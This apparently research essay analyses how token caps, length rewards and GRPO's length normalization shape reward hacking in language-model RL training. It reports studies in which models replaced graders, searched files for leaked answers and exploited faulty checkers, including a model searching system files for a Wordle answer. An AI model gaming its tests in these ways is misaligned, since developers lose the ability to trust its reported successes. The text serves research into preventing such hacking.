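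### Limits on tokens and turns

Developers cap the length of each attempt to control the cost of training. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited Qwen3-8B to 6,144 tokens per attempt during training but allowed 32,768 during testing. An attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer normally earns nothing, however well it was going. Wu and colleagues show one attempt that reached its limit partway through a code comment.

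If honest attempts would succeed 40% of the time without a length cap, and the cap cuts off a quarter of those successes, the honest success rate falls to 30%. The cap doesn't affect a short hack. It could matter more on very hard tasks. If the model solves a task only in its longest rollouts, the cap can remove every honest success, so that a hack is the only rollout in its group that earns reward.

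The nearest evidence comes from games with limited turns. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five already trained models on text games with two planted exploits, a file containing the solution and a bug in the rules. It made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and Tower of Hanoi harder by increasing the disks from three to seven, which raises the shortest legal solution from 7 moves to 127. The planted bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a large disk sit on a smaller one, so 13 moves are enough for seven disks.

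Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. Wordle limited the number of guesses, but searching files for the answer didn't use any up. In some transcripts, the models mention this limit directly. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had one guess left, judged that it was unlikely to deduce the word, and searched the system files for it.

The study tested finished models, so it shows how models respond to a token limit but not what they would learn from training under one. It also had only ten runs for each combination of model, game and difficulty. A tight limit could reduce some hacks, since GPT-5 mini found more shortcuts in the train puzzles when it reasoned for longer. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model under different token limits and counted its hacks, so a link between these limits and learned test gaming is still an inference.

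### Rewards for short answers

Some developers do put a price on tokens, because long reasoning is expensive to run. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies a reward for correctness by a reward for length:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{acc}} \cdot R_{\text{token}}$$

Correct answers within a token budget earn more the shorter they are. Wrong answers and answers over the budget earn nothing. Multiplying the length reward by correctness keeps the model from earning that reward with short wrong answers, but it doesn't prevent hacks, because the verifier counts them as correct. With a budget of 800 tokens, a 1,000-token solution would earn 0 and a 100-token hack would earn close to the maximum.

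A small bonus for brevity can strongly reinforce a hack under GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass, and seven are 1,000-token solutions while one is a 100-token hack. Without a length term, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. Now suppose passing rollouts under 500 tokens get an extra 0.05, so the hack gets a reward of 1.05 and each solution gets 1. As with the small credit for code that runs, GRPO enlarges the difference, giving the hack an advantage of +2.65 and each solution −0.38.

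*EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for any secondary reward. Once all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the secondary reward alone determines the advantages, and a wrong answer can be reinforced just for being short. For this reason, its training uses rewards of 0 and 1 wherever possible. In test gaming, a length bonus could let a hack keep spreading on tasks the model has already mastered, where the hack would otherwise not be reinforced.

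Models do exploit length rewards. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports that the ShorterBetter method kept shortening a 7-billion-parameter model's answers until the thinking section was empty. Performance was stable for the first 200 steps and then got worse. The model was gaming the length reward, not the test of correctness. It is reasonable to predict that a length reward also makes models fool their tests more often, but nobody seems to have tested this.

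### How GRPO weights short rollouts

GRPO's original formula favors short successes even when the reward doesn't. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its $t$-th token divided by that token's probability when it was sampled. Dividing by $L_i$ splits a rollout's advantage among its tokens. If a 100-token hack and a 1,000-token solution both have an advantage of 1.73, each token's share is 0.0173 in the hack and 0.00173 in the solution.

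| What the loss divides by | Push per token, hack to solution | Push summed over the rollout, hack to solution |
|---|---|---|
| The rollout's own length | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The same number for every rollout | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The push per token probably matters more for hacking, because a few early tokens determine whether the model attempts the problem or replaces the grader. Most tokens in a program are nearly certain once the model has chosen an approach. Dividing by length makes the push on those few early tokens ten times as large in the hack as in the solution.

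The advantage goes to short rollouts, though, and a hack can occur in a long one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, a set of 169 records of research agents that hacked. The median record has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. The builders inserted the hacks in 128 of the records, so this figure partly reflects their design. Still, an agent that tries honestly for hours and then copies an answer gains nothing from this division. The division also gives a short hack that fails a larger penalty per token, so training removes a short hack faster if it rarely works.

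In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues criticized dividing by response length because it favors brevity among correct answers but reduces the penalty per token on long wrong ones. Researchers had taken the increasingly long responses of models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign of growing reasoning ability, but this bias could explain part of the increase in length. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

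Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, kept producing longer responses even as the reward leveled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. The experiment compared length and accuracy and did not include a loophole for the model to exploit.

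Measurements suggest that ordinary GRPO only weakly favors short successful answers. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 training steps. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a later algorithm that also divides by answer length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the corrected formula and found the same trends as with standard GRPO.

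Many later recipes have dropped the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the standard fixes for GRPO. Liu, Wang and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. The question of weighting comes up again with coding agents, because software may split one long rollout into several training samples. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the average rollout became 2.41 samples, and only 36% of rollouts were not split. A developer then has to decide whether each sample, each rollout or each token should count equally.

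No experiment seems to have switched the division on and off in a hackable environment. It clearly isn't necessary for hacking, however. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained their hacking models with RLOO, whose formula has no such division, and the models learned to hack anyway. (Software for RLOO could still add the division, as it did for PPO.)

### One trick instead of many solutions

A model can learn a single edit that disables a grader more easily than it can learn hundreds of algorithms, because each time the edit succeeds, the reward makes the model more likely to use it on the next problem.

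*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied how much practice a reusable skill needs, using small models that play a game about opening chests. The usual tool is a key, and the skill is switching to a hammer when the key fails. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' initial training text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it during reinforcement learning. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning left the models worse than before. The skill had to succeed often enough across all the problems in the run, not on any one chest. Switching tools is a legitimate skill, but successes would add up in the same way for a hack that works on many tasks.

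A model can learn a hack that works on only some of its training problems. In another experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, the prompt included a hint that revealed the answer in only about 25% of the training problems, all from one source. The model still learned to use the hint where it was present.

Finding a hack can take a long search, but the model may need to search only once. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. A model often needed several games to find the solution file, but once it had hacked one game, it almost always hacked later ones. In this experiment the model kept the hack in its memory of earlier games, whereas reinforcement learning would store it in the updated weights.

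It is hard to show that ease of learning itself increases hacking. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that a strategy that is faster to learn can prevail over another that starts with the same success rate. The contrast between EleutherAI's models, which learned slowly, and the Countdown models, which adopted a single edit, fits this prediction, but those projects also used different models, tasks and prompts. A proper test would keep the tasks fixed and vary only how many different hacks a model needs to pass them.

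### Hacks that take more work

If the main advantage of hacking were saving tokens, hacked rollouts should be shorter than honest ones, and sometimes they are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run in which a faulty example gave high reward to bare final answers. The average response fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens in 58 steps, and accuracy on other mathematics problems dropped later.

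In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model had to pick the better of two research ideas. After about 23,000 steps, its responses became extremely long and its reward collapsed. It then switched to nine-token answers with no reasoning, and its reward recovered. The paper calls this reward hacking, although picking the right idea without explaining why is arguably a legitimate answer. The model had produced long responses for thousands of steps and abandoned them only after they stopped earning reward.

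Other rollouts get longer or stay the same length. The wrong programs that passed Zhang's tests were 24 to 29 tokens longer than correct ones, though these were mistakes, not hacks. Gui's models also searched at length for leaked fixes. A long search can still earn reward reliably because only one step has to succeed, while a solution needs every step to work. A 40-step solution with 95% reliability at each step works 13% of the time. If a leaked answer exists and each of 40 search commands has a 5% chance of finding it, the search succeeds 87% of the time.

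The clearest case is another experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, in which a faulty checker accepted any negative number as a correct answer. The trained models could have written only "−1", but they wrote out their usual reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. The hack saved no tokens, but it guaranteed the reward. In a coding version of the experiment, a smaller model did drop its reasoning entirely, so training can lead to a shorter response but doesn't always.

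Wang, Joshi and colleagues also cut off models' reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately. Models that had learned to use a leaked answer could earn the reward when cut off much earlier than honest models could. Yet the length of their written reasoning changed during training in much the same way as it did for honest models.

Under an ordinary outcome reward, the hack's main advantage is therefore that each attempt is more likely to succeed. Total tokens matter when a cap cuts off honest work, the reward favors brevity, or the loss is divided by length. Developers can change all three, but the hack would still work 86% of the time, compared with 13% for the solution.

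Researchers could test this directly in the LeetCode environment with the replaceable test function. One version would require the replacement function to include 1,000 tokens of fixed text, making the hack longer but no less reliable. Another would keep the hack short but have the grader ignore it half the time. If reliability matters more than length, the second change should slow the spread of hacking much more than the first.
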